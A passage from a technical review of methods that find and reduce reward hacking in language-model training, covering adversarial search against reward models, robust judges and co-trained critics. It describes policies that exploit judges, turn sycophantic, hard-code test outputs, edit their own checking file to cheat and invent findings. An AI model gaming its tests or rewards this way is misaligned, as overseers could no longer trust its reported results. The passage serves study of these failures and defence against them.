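2. Train a search model by reinforcement learning to write responses that R₁ scores highly and R₂ scores very low.
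3. Keep only the responses that R₁ scores above the starting policy's average for that prompt and on which the two models disagree unusually strongly.
4. Pair each of these with an ordinary response from the starting policy. Label the ordinary response "preferred" and the found one "rejected".
5. Add about 1,000 such pairs to the original preference data and train a new reward model from scratch.
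6. Repeat the search against the new reward model, and stop when it no longer succeeds.

The search model starts as an ordinary chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For a response y to a prompt x, its reward is

R₁(x, y) − λ · R₂(x, y) if R₁(x, y) > T(x)

R₁(x, y) minus a large constant otherwise

T(x) is the average score that R₁ gives the starting policy's responses to that prompt. The constant is large enough that a response scoring below T(x) always earns less than one scoring above it. Bukharin and colleagues set λ between 8 and 12, so R₂'s low score counts for far more than R₁'s high one.

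The reason for the unequal weights is that two reward models can disagree about how good a response is while both rating it well. These scores are made up for illustration, with T(x) = 0:

| Response | R₁ | R₂ | Reward if λ = 1 | Reward if λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models rate it above average | 4 | 1 | 3 | −6 |
| Only R₁ rates it above average | 0.5 | −2 | 2.5 | 20.5 |

With equal weights, the search would favour the first response, which is probably good, whereas with λ = 10 it strongly favours the second. When Bukharin and colleagues used equal weights, the success rate on the strict test fell from 93 to 16 per cent. Removing the threshold T(x) reduced it to zero, presumably because the search could then earn its reward with text that fooled neither model, since both scored it badly.

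The filter in step 3 keeps responses whose disagreement, again measured as R₁ − λR₂, is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the starting policy's average. If the values are normally distributed, only about 2.5 per cent of the starting policy's responses would pass. Without the filter, the strict success rate was 73 per cent.

Bukharin and colleagues pair each response that fools the old reward model, R₁, with a preferred response that R₁ scores lower but still above the starting policy's average. R₁ therefore ranks every new pair in the wrong order.

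### What the search found

Bukharin and colleagues also attacked three public reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench, a benchmark of how often reward models pick the better of two responses. Four annotators judged 50 pairs per method without knowing which method had produced them. The table gives the share of pairs in which they confirmed that the reward model had preferred the worse response.

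| Reward model under attack | Over-optimised policy | Adv-RM search |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 20% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 24% | 83% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 18% | 79% |

The flaws were surprisingly crude. One model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, another failed to penalize nonsense in the middle of a long answer, and the third rewarded text with no punctuation. Attacks on one model rarely worked on another, and never between the two Nemotron models. Flaws found in one judge are therefore little help in repairing the next, and the developer has to repeat the search for each.

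Two language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 405B, also checked the attacks. For the Skywork model and the larger Nemotron model, they confirmed about as many as the human annotators did. For the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model, the annotators confirmed 83 per cent, DeepSeek-R1 71 per cent and Llama 405B only 24 per cent. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the attacks may fool the language models too. A developer who relied on a single large model to check the attacks could therefore discard many real errors for some judges.

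### What retraining achieved

After two rounds of search and retraining, the search no longer found outputs that fooled the judge, and further rounds did little to improve the policy. Two rounds take about three times as much compute as ordinary RLHF.

Bukharin and colleagues then trained policies against the repaired reward models. In the simulation, the best gold score was only slightly higher than with ordinary training, but the later decline was much smaller. With reward models trained on real human preferences, the policy continued to improve on its starting point for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary training. Language models and the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model judged that improvement on 128 prompts. The main benefit, a policy that stays good for longer, matters most to a developer who can't tell when to stop training.

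Retraining hardly changed the reward model's results on ordinary tests. Its RewardBench score rose from 83.29 to 83.99, with small losses on chat and safety and gains on reasoning and the harder chat questions. This makes sense because the benchmark contains few responses like the ones the search produced. A developer therefore can't use a standard accuracy score to tell how easily a policy will exploit the judge.

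Adding about 1,000 pairs produced the best policy, and adding more made it worse. Bukharin and colleagues think the responses the search model finds are too similar to one another, so the reward model overfits to them. The problem with style that Kirchner and colleagues encountered could also contribute. The search model wrote the rejected response in every new pair and the starting policy wrote the preferred one, so a reward model can rank these pairs correctly by recognising which model wrote each response.

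*HARVE* (2026) uses such examples without retraining. A reward model's last step computes the score by multiplying its internal representation of a response by a fixed vector of weights. HARVE uses a small set of matched good and hacked responses to estimate which directions in the representation are associated with hacking, then removes them from the weight vector. In tests on eight reward models, it beat retraining on robustness and preserved general accuracy. It still needs matched examples of the flaw, so it could replace step 5 of Adv-RM but not the search for examples.

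### Good work that looks unfamiliar

Adv-RM labels a response as bad because it is unfamiliar and because R₂ scores it low. Bukharin and colleagues reason that such a response is probably poor because it is far from the expert answers in the preference data. They also measured the correlation between the two reward models' disagreement and the gold score. It was −0.70 for responses from the search model, so stronger disagreement usually meant a worse response, but −0.05 for ordinary responses, which is practically no relationship.

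The correlation of −0.70 supports the labels in the simulation, but it comes from text that the search model wrote to get a low score from R₂, so it provides little evidence about good but unusual responses. A short story told entirely through shopping lists might be excellent, and R₂ might score it very low because its training data contained nothing similar. If R₁ rated the story highly, the filter would keep it, and step 4 would label it worse than an average story from the starting policy.

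Human annotators did not confirm 17 per cent of the attacks for one Nemotron model and 21 per cent for the other. In some of those cases they may have found the two responses equally good, which is a milder error than preferring the one labelled "rejected". If the same rates held for the 1,000 added pairs, around 200 would have labels that people don't support. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with a different search. Only 71 per cent of what their best search objective produced was genuine exploitation, and Beigi, Jin and colleagues warn against treating every high-scoring find as a bad response.

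Wrong labels are probably rare in the first round, when the search can succeed with gibberish and missing punctuation, but they may become more common once retraining has removed the crude flaws. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, early sneaky solutions had several obvious mistakes, while later ones were mostly sound with one subtle error. A program could still mark the later solutions as wrong. But an essay or piece of advice that is mostly sound and scores highly might simply be good, and only a capable reader could tell.

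Another, more general drawback is that every added pair trains the reward model to score writing like the starting policy's above unfamiliar writing, even though the purpose of reinforcement learning is to improve on the starting policy. Part of the benefit may therefore come from keeping the policy close to where it started, much as a KL penalty does. The small gain in the best gold score is consistent with this but doesn't prove it.

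### Errors that both reward models share

The opposite problem arises when R₁ and R₂ both overrate a response. If both add two points for a confident tone, R₂'s extra points reduce the search's reward for a confidently wrong answer by 10 × 2 = 20 points. The search therefore avoids shared errors, even though the policy can benefit from them just as much as from any others. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss a bad response when all the reward models rate it highly, and they call for a better way to detect unfamiliar text.

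How much this matters depends on how similar the two models are. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned each of five separately pretrained language models five times, producing 25 reward models for each task and model size. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary data. But when one reward model was used to choose the response it scored highest from many, models that shared its pretraining also tended to overrate that response, while models with different pretraining scored it much lower. Combining models with different pretraining still left some faults. Assistants trained on the combined score overused formulaic answer formats, and summarisers wrote too much, because all the reward models had similar biases.

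In Adv-RM's simulation, R₁ and R₂ had the same pretrained base and labels, differing only in the order of the training data. According to Eisenstein and colleagues' results, this is close to the weakest cross-check available. The search still found plenty of errors, but it had little chance of finding any that came from the shared base model or labels. For the public reward models, Bukharin and colleagues used a separately developed model as R₂, which should be a better check.

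Adding more reward models doesn't solve the problem completely. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that the scores alone can never reveal a shared error. They write each judge's score as true quality plus that judge's error. Now take any property h of a response, such as its confident tone, and compare two cases:

score = q + (e + h), where every judge wrongly rewards the property

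score = (q + h) + e, where the property really does make the response better

Each judge gives each response the same score in both cases, so no calculation based on the scores can distinguish the cases. The developer therefore needs outside evidence about quality.

They also calculate what disagreement does measure. If each of two judges has an error made up of a shared part c and an independent part u, then

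variance of the error in their average score = Var(c) + Var(u)/2

expected disagreement = Var(u)/2

The shared part, Var(c), doesn't appear in the second line, so two judges that rarely disagree may still be making the same errors. With Var(c) = 1 and Var(u) = 0.2, the disagreement is only 0.1 while the error variance is 1.1. With Var(c) = 0 and Var(u) = 2, the disagreement is ten times larger, but the error variance is slightly smaller, at 1.

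A policy can find these shared errors without help from a search model. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a policy trained on grade-school math against several evaluators. The reward was smoother than with one evaluator, but late in training it kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

#### A comparison on flattery and test-gaming

Beigi and colleagues compared Adv-RM with other methods, including retraining on outputs from their own search model, the Hacker. The Hacker is trained to score highly on a single frozen reward model while evading a detector that reads the reward model's internal representations. Its reward doesn't depend on a second reward model, so it can still exploit errors that two reward models share. The table shows results for policies based on Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy here means abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees,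 and gaming means passing a coding task's tests by tricks such as hard-coding the expected outputs.

| Reward used to train the policy | Sycophancy | Gaming | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 67.6% | 56.9% | 79.2 |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 40.6% | 66.9 |
| Reward model retrained with Adv-RM | 47.6% | 36.4% | 72.8 |
| Reward model retrained on Hacker outputs | 43.1% | 32.3% | 70.4 |

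Beigi and colleagues attribute Adv-RM's weaker result on sycophancy to biases that both of its reward models learned from the preference data. This is plausible, since people often like being agreed with, though Adv-RM still lowered the sycophancy rate by 20 percentage points. The policy's rate was 34.1 per cent before any reinforcement learning, so each method left much of the increase from training in place.

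Both kinds of retraining also made the policy less helpful than it was with the original reward model. Some of the rejected examples may have been good responses, which would explain the drop, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

Their preferred method leaves the reward model as it is and reduces the reward for any response that the detector flags. It did better on all three measures, with 36.4 per cent sycophancy, 18.4 per cent gaming and a helpfulness score of 78.6. They say this is because retraining is a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get around, while the detector checks every response. But they also freeze the detector before policy training begins, so it is a one-time fix too. Its advantage could equally come from information in the reward model's internal representations that a single score discards.

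### Damaging a response on purpose

Adv-RM's labels are uncertain because it has to judge whether an unfamiliar response is bad. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) avoid this judgment in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* by slightly damaging an existing response and training the reward model not to score the damaged copy higher than the original. This requires no labeling, because a random typo or an irrelevant sentence almost never improves a response.

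Their combined training uses four kinds of change:

- simple edits, which insert, delete or swap characters and words;
- guided swaps, which use the reward model's own gradients to choose replacement words likely to raise the score;
- injections, which insert an unrelated sentence;
- small shifts in the numerical representations of the words, in whichever direction most increases the reward model's loss.

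For the first three, they add a penalty to the usual loss:

w · max(0, r(damaged) − r(original))²

If the original scores 1.0 and the damaged copy scores 1.4, the penalty is 0.16w. If the copy scores 0.7, there is no penalty. For the shifts, the added term is instead the ordinary preference loss computed on the shifted representations, which trains the reward model to rank the pair correctly despite the shifts.

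To test the result, they edited rejected responses repeatedly until one outscored the preferred response, for up to 512 steps. For injections, they counted how often an unrelated sentence raised the score of a good response. These are the success rates against a reward model with 3 billion parameters:

| Attack | Ordinary training | Combined training |
|---|---|---|
| Simple edits | 93.3% | 62.7% |
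| Guided swaps | 95.3% | 64.7% |
| Natural-sounding swaps proposed by another language model | 99.3% | 97.0% |
| Injected sentence | 2.33% | 0.03% |

The third attack was the only one missing from the training, and it still nearly always worked, although it needed more steps. Training on a single kind of damage gave uneven protection against the others. For example, training on guided swaps did little to prevent injections. Tamber and colleagues stress that no method made a model perfectly robust to any attack. Some of the high success rates reflect their generous limit of 512 steps, which they chose to make differences between the models visible.

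Policies trained against the reward models from combined training also stayed closer to the starting policy, measured by KL divergence per token, and stronger adversarial training kept them closer still. For the 8-billion-parameter policy, Gemini 3 Flash compared responses on about 1,800 prompts. It chose the response from the policy trained with the more robust reward model in about 46 per cent of comparisons and the response from the policy trained with the ordinary one in 39 to 43 per cent, with the rest tied. The difference is statistically significant but small.

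Tamber and colleagues interpret the two results together as a sign of less reward hacking. Lower KL divergence alone would be weak evidence of that. The preference result makes the interpretation more convincing, but it relies on one language model as judge. They also compared the policies only after training, so the experiment doesn't show whether the decline in quality started later, as it did with Adv-RM.

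Deliberately damaging replies gives reliable labels, but it covers only the flaws a developer thinks to introduce. A flattering reply, or one padded with true but useless detail, isn't a damaged copy of a better reply, so this training doesn't directly address it. Adv-RM can find flaws that nobody anticipated, but its labels are less certain. Since both methods produce ordinary training examples for the same reward model, a developer could combine them and use a small labelling budget on the outputs from Adv-RM's search that look most like good work.

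Tamber and colleagues also found that accuracy on held-out preferences can mislead developers choosing between the resulting judges. At its highest strength, their adversarial training produced a reward model that predicted held-out preferences worse than the ordinary one, yet policies trained against it won more comparisons. A developer choosing between those two by their held-out results would have picked the worse one for training. A medium-strength version had better held-out results than the high-strength one, but the policies trained against the two showed no significant difference. Training a policy against each candidate and having people compare the policies' outputs is slower, but it directly tests how well each judge works for training.

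## Training judge and policy together against outside evidence

Co-evolution updates the judge and the policy in the same loop, instead of pausing policy training to repair the judge. People can't label each batch fast enough to keep up, so the outside evidence has to come from another source. Researchers have tried expert-written answers, a rule that recognises some good answers, and a validator that checks one claim at a time.

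### A rule that recognises some good answers

Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, trained a reward model and a policy together on maths problems with known answers. Their rule is Math-Verify, a program that extracts the final answer from a response and compares it with the reference answer. It often fails to recognise a correct answer in an unusual format. Hong and colleagues measured this on the maths part of VerifyBench, a benchmark of responses already labelled correct or incorrect:

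| | Rule accepts | Rule rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct response | 345 | 204 |
| Incorrect response | 15 | 534 |

The rule accepts 360 responses, and 96 per cent of them are correct (its precision). But it accepts only 63 per cent of the correct responses (its recall), and 28 per cent of the responses it rejects are correct. A reward model trained to mark down everything the rule rejects would therefore learn to mark down unusual formats, so Cooper uses the rule to pick positive examples and gets its negative examples another way.

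Each training step has two stages. In the first, the policy writes 16 responses to each problem. The reward model reads the problem, the reference answer and a response, and returns a score between 0 and 1. GRPO then updates the policy. The second stage updates the reward model:

1. Pick at random one response that the rule accepts.
2. Have an assistant language model rewrite it so that it arrives at a wrong answer.
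3. Run the rule on the rewritten version, and try again if the rule accepts it.
4. Update the reward model on the pair by minimising −ln σ(R(q, a, o⁺) − R(q, a, o⁻)).

Here q is the problem, a is the reference answer, o⁺ is the accepted response and o⁻ is the spoiled copy. This is the usual preference loss with the reference answer added to the input. A problem that yields no valid pair isn't used to train the reward model.

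Step 3 relies on the rule's rejections, which are less reliable than its acceptances. If a rewritten response stayed correct, a rule with 63 per cent recall would wrongly reject it more than a third of the time. The true rate is probably lower, because each rewrite starts from a response whose format the program could read.

#### What the rule and the reward model each contributed

Hong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with three different rewards and tested it on five maths benchmarks. These are the averages of the five results:

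| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 54.57% |
| Rule alone | 57.48% |
| Frozen reward model | 29.17% |
| Cooper | 58.02% |

The paper reports an average of 38.91 for the frozen reward model, but the five results in that row average 29.17, so the collapse was worse than the reported average suggests. The reported average for the untrained model, 54.93, is also slightly wrong.

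The collapse began around step 120. The frozen model's reward jumped to nearly 1.0, while accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark fell from 58 per cent to below 52. Under Cooper, the reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy kept rising.

On VerifyBench, the frozen reward model scored 89.4 per cent, and the one in the Cooper run stayed around 89.7 per cent throughout. As with Adv-RM, accuracy on a fixed test did not indicate how easily a policy could exploit the judge.

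The rule alone is the most useful baseline for Cooper, because training with it never collapsed. Cooper gains 0.54 points over the rule, and 0.50 points when the policy is Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Hong and colleagues report one figure for each method, with no spread across training runs, so some of that gain may be chance. Co-training here mainly removed the risk of collapse that the learned reward model had introduced.

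They suggest that the approach would extend to any field with partial verification, but it needs a rule under which nearly every response that passes is good, and open-ended work rarely has one. For example, a program can confirm that the sources cited in a research report exist, but a report that passes may still be badly argued. The reward model would then learn from bad reports labeled as positive examples.

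### Expert answers as the standard

Examples of good work are much easier to find than rules for recognising it. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) gives the example of highly upvoted answers on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. Its method, RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization), trains a judge to tell an expert's answer from the policy's and rewards the policy when the judge picks wrongly. The method needs no annotators, because the developer already knows where each answer came from.

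The idea comes from generative adversarial imitation learning, which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016 for control tasks. They adapted it from generative adversarial networks, in which one model produces data, such as images, and a second model learns to tell it from real data. As the second model improves, the first has to produce more convincing data.

#### Why imitation amounts to learning a reward

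The most direct way to learn from expert answers is supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability that the policy gives them. This becomes difficult when the policy reasons before it answers. The probability of answer a to question q is then a sum over every chain of reasoning z that could lead to it:

π(a | q) = Σ_z π(a, z | q)

There are far too many chains to add up. Cai and colleagues instead look for a reward r under which the best policy would give the expert answers high probability. With a KL penalty of strength τ, that best policy has a known form:

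π\*(a | q) = π₀(a | q) · exp(r(a, q)/τ) / Z(q)

Z(q) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Now take the log-probability that π\* gives to the expert answers and differentiate it with respect to the judge's parameters. The term r/τ contributes the change in reward on expert answers. The term −ln Z(q) contributes the change in reward on the policy's own answers, with a minus sign, because the derivative of ln Z(q) is an average over π\*:

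gradient = (1/τ) · [average of ∇r over expert answers − average of ∇r over π\*'s answers]

Each judge update therefore raises the scores of expert answers and lowers those of the policy's answers. If the policy answered exactly as the experts do, the two averages would cancel and the judge would stop changing. The derivation assumes the best policy for the current reward, but in practice the current policy takes its place.

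#### Comparing two answers, with ties

In the simplest version, the judge reads one answer and labels it "expert" or "policy". Cai and colleagues found this unstable. As the policy approaches the experts, a judge with nothing to compare against drifts towards guessing, and its guesses become a noisy reward. RARO's judge therefore reads an expert answer and a policy answer to the same question, and it may declare a tie:

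| Verdict | Judge's reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Declares a tie | t_judge | t_policy |
| Picks the policy's answer | 0 | 1 |

The best values tried for DeepMath, a set of difficult maths problems, were 0.55 for t_judge and 0.6 for t_policy. A judge with a 52 per cent chance of choosing correctly gets an average reward of 0.52 by choosing and 0.55 by declaring a tie, so it does better to choose only when that chance is above 55 per cent. When the judge can't tell the answers apart, the policy gets 0.6 instead of a random 0 or 1.

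A single language model plays both roles, with different prompts. Half of the pairs it trains on as a judge contain answers saved from earlier in training. Without these saved answers, the policy cycled through a fixed set of tricks, returning to old ones when the judge could no longer detect them. Wolf and colleagues listed this cycle of repair and new exploit as one possible outcome of repeated refreshing. On DeepMath, removing the saved answers lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy from 41.3 to 35.4 per cent, the largest drop from removing any component.

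#### Results on maths and poems

Cai and colleagues tested RARO on Qwen2.5 models. The tasks included Countdown, which requires combining four integers with arithmetic to make 24, and writing poems. GPT-5 compared each poem with an expert's poem on the same prompt, so a policy as good as the experts would win about half the comparisons.

| Training method | Countdown (1.5B) | DeepMath (7B) | Poem win rate (7B) |
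|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on expert answers | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with a correctness check | 57.7% | 66.2% | – |

On DeepMath, the best other method without a correctness check reached 49.3 per cent. RARO recovered most of the benefit of a correctness check on Countdown but less of it on DeepMath, where judging an answer often means solving the problem. The poetry task is closest to this report's subject. GPT-5 took no part in the training, so the policy could not learn its particular weaknesses, although GPT-5 may still have preferences that human readers don't share. During training on poems, the model's rewards as policy and as judge oscillated, an instability common in two-player training.

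#### A separate and larger judge

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler arrangement called reinforced adversarial learning. The judge is a separate model that is given one answer, without the reasoning behind it, and estimates the probability that the answer came from the reference set. The policy receives that probability as its reward. Because the models are separate, the judge can be much larger than the policy.

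The judge's size mattered a great deal. In Countdown-Code, where the policy writes an arithmetic expression into a small program, the policy solved 71.8 per cent of the test problems when trained with a 1.7-billion-parameter judge and 87.8 per cent with a 32-billion-parameter judge. Training on the correctness check itself gave 85.8 per cent. On four-digit multiplication, the policy solved 94.9 per cent with a 4-billion-parameter judge and 93.8 per cent with the check.

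These results show that a capable judge can learn what makes an answer correct from examples alone, but they don't show that the judge is a better reward than a check. The margins of error overlap, and Bou and colleagues trained the learned-judge runs for longer. On a chemistry task, the largest judge beat the check by 81.6 to 67.9 per cent, but supervised fine-tuning on the same references reached 94.5 per cent, so reinforcement learning was a poor choice for that task.

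Another experiment compared the method with a frozen judge on open-ended writing. The policy was told only to write a credible research abstract, and all the reference abstracts were biomedical. The frozen judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, was given a real abstract alongside each generated one and told that the real ones were biomedical. The reward it gave rose steadily, but by the end 125 of 128 generated abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters. With a 14-billion-parameter judge trained alongside the policy, nearly all the abstracts became biomedical, and their variety recovered after an early dip.

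A judge that keeps training can prevent this kind of collapse because it can learn to spot whatever the policy overuses. Once most generated abstracts mention oysters and hardly any real ones do, the judge can tell them apart by topic alone. However, the frozen judge was a different model that was prompted and had no training on the references, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of continual updates from the benefit of any training on the references.

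#### Convincing is not the same as good

In their last test, Bou and colleagues trained a policy to write the abstract of a US National Institutes of Health grant application from its title. The policy had 32 billion parameters and the judge 235 billion. People who had or were working towards a biomedical PhD then read a real and a generated abstract and tried to pick out the generated one. They were wrong in 55 per cent of comparisons, with a margin of error of 9 points, so they did no better than chance. They were wrong 44 per cent of the time with abstracts from the policy before training, and between 21 and 37 per cent with those from three leading commercial models. Five language models given the same task were wrong 35 per cent of the time on average with the trained policy's abstracts, and at most 4 per cent with those from the other systems.

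Bou and colleagues read some of the later abstracts and found more coherent arguments, with hypotheses built on preliminary findings and experiments to test them. But the policy had only a title, so it invented those findings. Training it to imitate real abstracts rewarded plausible fabrication, because real abstracts report preliminary findings and a judge that sees only a title and an abstract cannot check them. Bou and colleagues propose giving both models the real research results, so that the judge could detect invented ones.

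Any judge trained this way learns what expert work looks like from the information it is given, so a policy can imitate that appearance without reproducing what makes the work valuable. A developer can reduce this problem by showing the judge whatever a careful reader would check the work against, such as source documents, data or the client's original question.

### Multiplying imitation by a check

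Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, combine the imitation reward with a separate test of success:

reward = c(y) · D(φ(y), x)

Here c(y) is 1 if the response passes the test and 0 if it fails. D is the judge's estimate of the probability that a person wrote the response. The function φ selects what the judge reads, such as the final code without the reasoning, or a summary of a story. Because c(y) and D are multiplied, a response that fails the test gets no reward, even if D is high.

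Their story experiment comes closest to open-ended training with a fixed judge. No program can check whether a story succeeds, so a fixed language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, supplied c(y) by judging whether the story was better than a human one. GPT-5.5 made the final comparisons. Training on the fixed verdict alone gave the highest win rate, but more than half the stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10 per cent of human stories. Training on both the verdict and the imitation reward raised the win rate from 2 to 22 per cent, only slightly below the rate for the verdict alone, and kept the mix of tones and styles much closer to that of human stories.

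A short calculation shows how the product discourages the habit. If the judge sees equal numbers of human and generated stories, the best possible estimate for a story with some property is

D = (human share) / (human share + policy's share)

where each share is the fraction of stories with that property. If tone were the only clue, an ominous story would get 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5) = 0.17 and any other story 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5) = 0.64. Between two stories that both pass, the one that isn't ominous earns almost four times as much. As ominous stories become rarer, the penalty shrinks, and it disappears when the policy's share matches the human one. The same mechanism would have acted on the "Okay" that spread through the counselling replies of Baldo and colleagues, provided that the counsellors used it less often.

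The effect was even clearer when the policy could cheat on the test. In Damani and colleagues' version of Countdown-Code, the policy could edit the file that checks its answer. Training on that check alone led to cheating in over 96 per cent of responses, even with a KL penalty. With the imitation reward, cheating rose briefly around step 30 and then fell to 1 per cent, while the share of problems truly solved rose from 20 to 60 per cent. This worked even though a tenth of the example answers contained cheating, but Damani and colleagues caution that the method works only when the examples show the desired behaviour.

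The choice of φ also affected the results. When the judge read whole stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the policy's stories swung between long and short. Summaries covering plot, style and tone gave the judge fewer shortcuts and made training steadier. Using summaries requires the developer to choose which properties the policy should copy, and another language model to describe them accurately.

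#### Whether imitation alone can teach correctness

Policies trained with the imitation reward alone learned to make small, human-looking edits to faulty programs but fixed no more of them. Adding a test of correctness raised the share of fixed programs from 50 to 65 per cent. Damani and colleagues conclude from these experiments that style is easier to learn from examples than correctness. This conclusion seems to conflict with the results from RARO and reinforced adversarial learning.

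The judges' abilities probably explain much of the difference. Damani and colleagues started the judge and the policy from the same model, which had 3 billion parameters for Countdown-Code. Bou and colleagues found that, on their version of that task, small judges stopped helping early, while a 32-billion-parameter judge caught up with the correctness check. RARO's judge reasons before giving its verdict and is given an expert answer alongside the policy's. Without the reasoning, accuracy on DeepMath fell from 41.3 to 35.9 per cent. But the studies also differ in their models and example answers, so this explanation needs a direct test.

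#### When the policy surpasses the experts

This training can only teach the policy to imitate the experts, because the formula for D penalises a response for being more common in the policy's writing than in theirs, whatever its quality. Suppose the policy discovers an unusually good way to explain a medical result and uses it in 20 per cent of its answers, while experts use it in 1 per cent. The best possible judge would give such an answer 0.01/(0.01 + 0.2) ≈ 0.05. Against that judge, the policy's highest possible average reward is 0.5, which it reaches only by writing exactly as the experts do, including their mistakes.

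A real judge falls short of this ideal, which may help for a while. Early in training, the experts' answers are better, so quality is a good clue to who wrote an answer. A judge that has learned to look for quality may keep rewarding it after the policy's answers become as good as the experts'. But continued training would then teach the judge to prefer the experts' answers even when the policy's were better. In RARO, for example, the judge is asked which answer is better but is rewarded for picking the expert's, so it would earn no reward for correctly choosing a better answer from the policy.

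None of these experiments tested what happens beyond that point. Cai and colleagues' best policy won a quarter of its comparisons with expert poems. In the maths tasks, the reference answers were already correct, so the policy could not improve on them. Human readers found that the generated grant abstracts matched real ones, but only in how real they looked.

Damani and colleagues multiply the imitation reward by a separate test of quality, which still gives the policy some incentive to improve, though the imitation part penalises anything experts wouldn't write. To go beyond the experts, a developer could use φ to limit the judge to properties worth copying, such as tone and layout, and score the content with another reward. Replacing the weaker expert answers with better ones as the policy improves would also let it improve further, but this takes more expert time.

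### A validator for single claims

Parts of a response are often easier to check than the whole. Someone can look up whether a biography gives the right birthplace without deciding how good the biography is. But checking every part takes a lot of work. An eight-sentence biography contains about 30 factual claims, and a program may have to handle an unlimited number of inputs. To reduce this work, *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2026) trains a critic to name the one requirement that a response is most likely to fail, and an external validator checks only that requirement. The reward comes from the validator, since the critic gives no score.

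#### The two-player objective

Let R(s, a, c) be 1 if response a to instruction s meets criterion c, and 0 if it doesn't. A response succeeds only if it meets every criterion, so its success is equal to its lowest result:

success = min over c of R(s, a, c)

Finding that minimum directly would mean checking every criterion. Wu and colleagues give the search to the critic and train the two models towards opposite goals:

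max over policies, min over critics, of the average of R(s, a, c)

The policy supplies a and the critic supplies c. If the critic found a failure whenever one existed, this would be equivalent to checking everything.

A somewhat unreliable critic lets the policy earn partial credit for partial improvement. For example, suppose a biography has 30 claims, of which 3 are false. A critic choosing at random would pick a false claim 10 per cent of the time, giving an average reward of 0.9. One that found a false claim 80 per cent of the time would give an average of 0.2. A perfect critic would give 0, even after the policy had corrected two of the three errors.

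For biographies, training repeats these steps:

1. The policy writes ten biographies of the same person.
2. For each one, the critic names a sentence and states a claim in it that is probably false.
3. The validator confirms that the sentence really makes the claim, then checks the claim against Wikipedia.
4. If the claim is false, the biography fails and the critic succeeds. If it is true, the biography passes and the critic fails.
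5. The policy learns to prefer biographies that passed, and the critic learns to prefer proposals that exposed an error.

Both models learn by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. To train the critic, Wu and colleagues collect four proposals for each biography.

#### How many checks it saves

The validator comes from FactScore, a tool that splits a text into single claims and reports the share that Wikipedia supports. Wu and colleagues trained on 120 people and tested on 50 others. These are the results for eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B:

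| Training method | Correct claims | Incorrect claims | FactScore | Checks in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | – |
| Fixed reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 | – |
| Every claim checked | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

RLAC used 5.7 times fewer checks than a method that checks every claim, and 4.4 times fewer for four-sentence biographies. Its lead in FactScore is small and it produced slightly fewer correct claims, so the reduction in checks is the clearer benefit.

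For programming, the critic proposes an input on which the program might fail. The average score across several coding benchmarks was 56.6 with RLAC, 55.9 with a reward from running a fixed set of tests, and 55.1 before training. The fixed-test method ran 7.86 million tests, 41 times as many as RLAC's 192,000. But it also trained on about 22,000 problems, while RLAC trained on 2,000, so it ran only 3.7 times as many tests per problem (about 357 against 96). Wu and colleagues point out that such tests take little compute to run, so reducing the number of checks matters much more for claims that require a search.

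#### What happens when the critic stops learning

A frozen critic became easier to evade. In the programming task, the share of its proposed tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3 to 33.9 per cent over three rounds, while the share for a critic that kept training stayed above 39 per cent. The policy trained against the frozen critic scored 92.1 per cent on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 coding problems, and full RLAC scored 93.3. That difference is only about two problems, so the frozen critic's falling detection rate is the stronger evidence.

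In the biography task, the policy exploited the frozen critic by learning to say less, which gave it fewer chances to make mistakes. With Qwen3-4B, it reached a FactScore of 0.825, slightly above the 0.817 from full RLAC. But its biographies contained 17.8 correct claims on average, down from 19.6 before training, while full RLAC raised the average to 21.6. The frozen critic looks better on FactScore alone, so a developer using this method should also track how much correct information the responses contain.

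#### What protects the validator

RLAC relies on a validator where other methods rely on a judge. Wu and colleagues tested this reliance by replacing the validator's verdicts with random ones, and FactScore fell to 0.607, below the untrained policy's 0.619. Consistent errors are worse than random ones because the policy or the critic can learn to exploit them.

The critic has the more obvious opportunity to game its reward. It is rewarded whenever the validator finds a claim false, so it could attribute a false claim to a biography that never made it. The validator therefore first confirms that the claim appears in the named sentence. That check doesn't help with true claims that Wikipedia doesn't support. If the critic learned to pick those, the policy would learn to leave out accurate but obscure facts.

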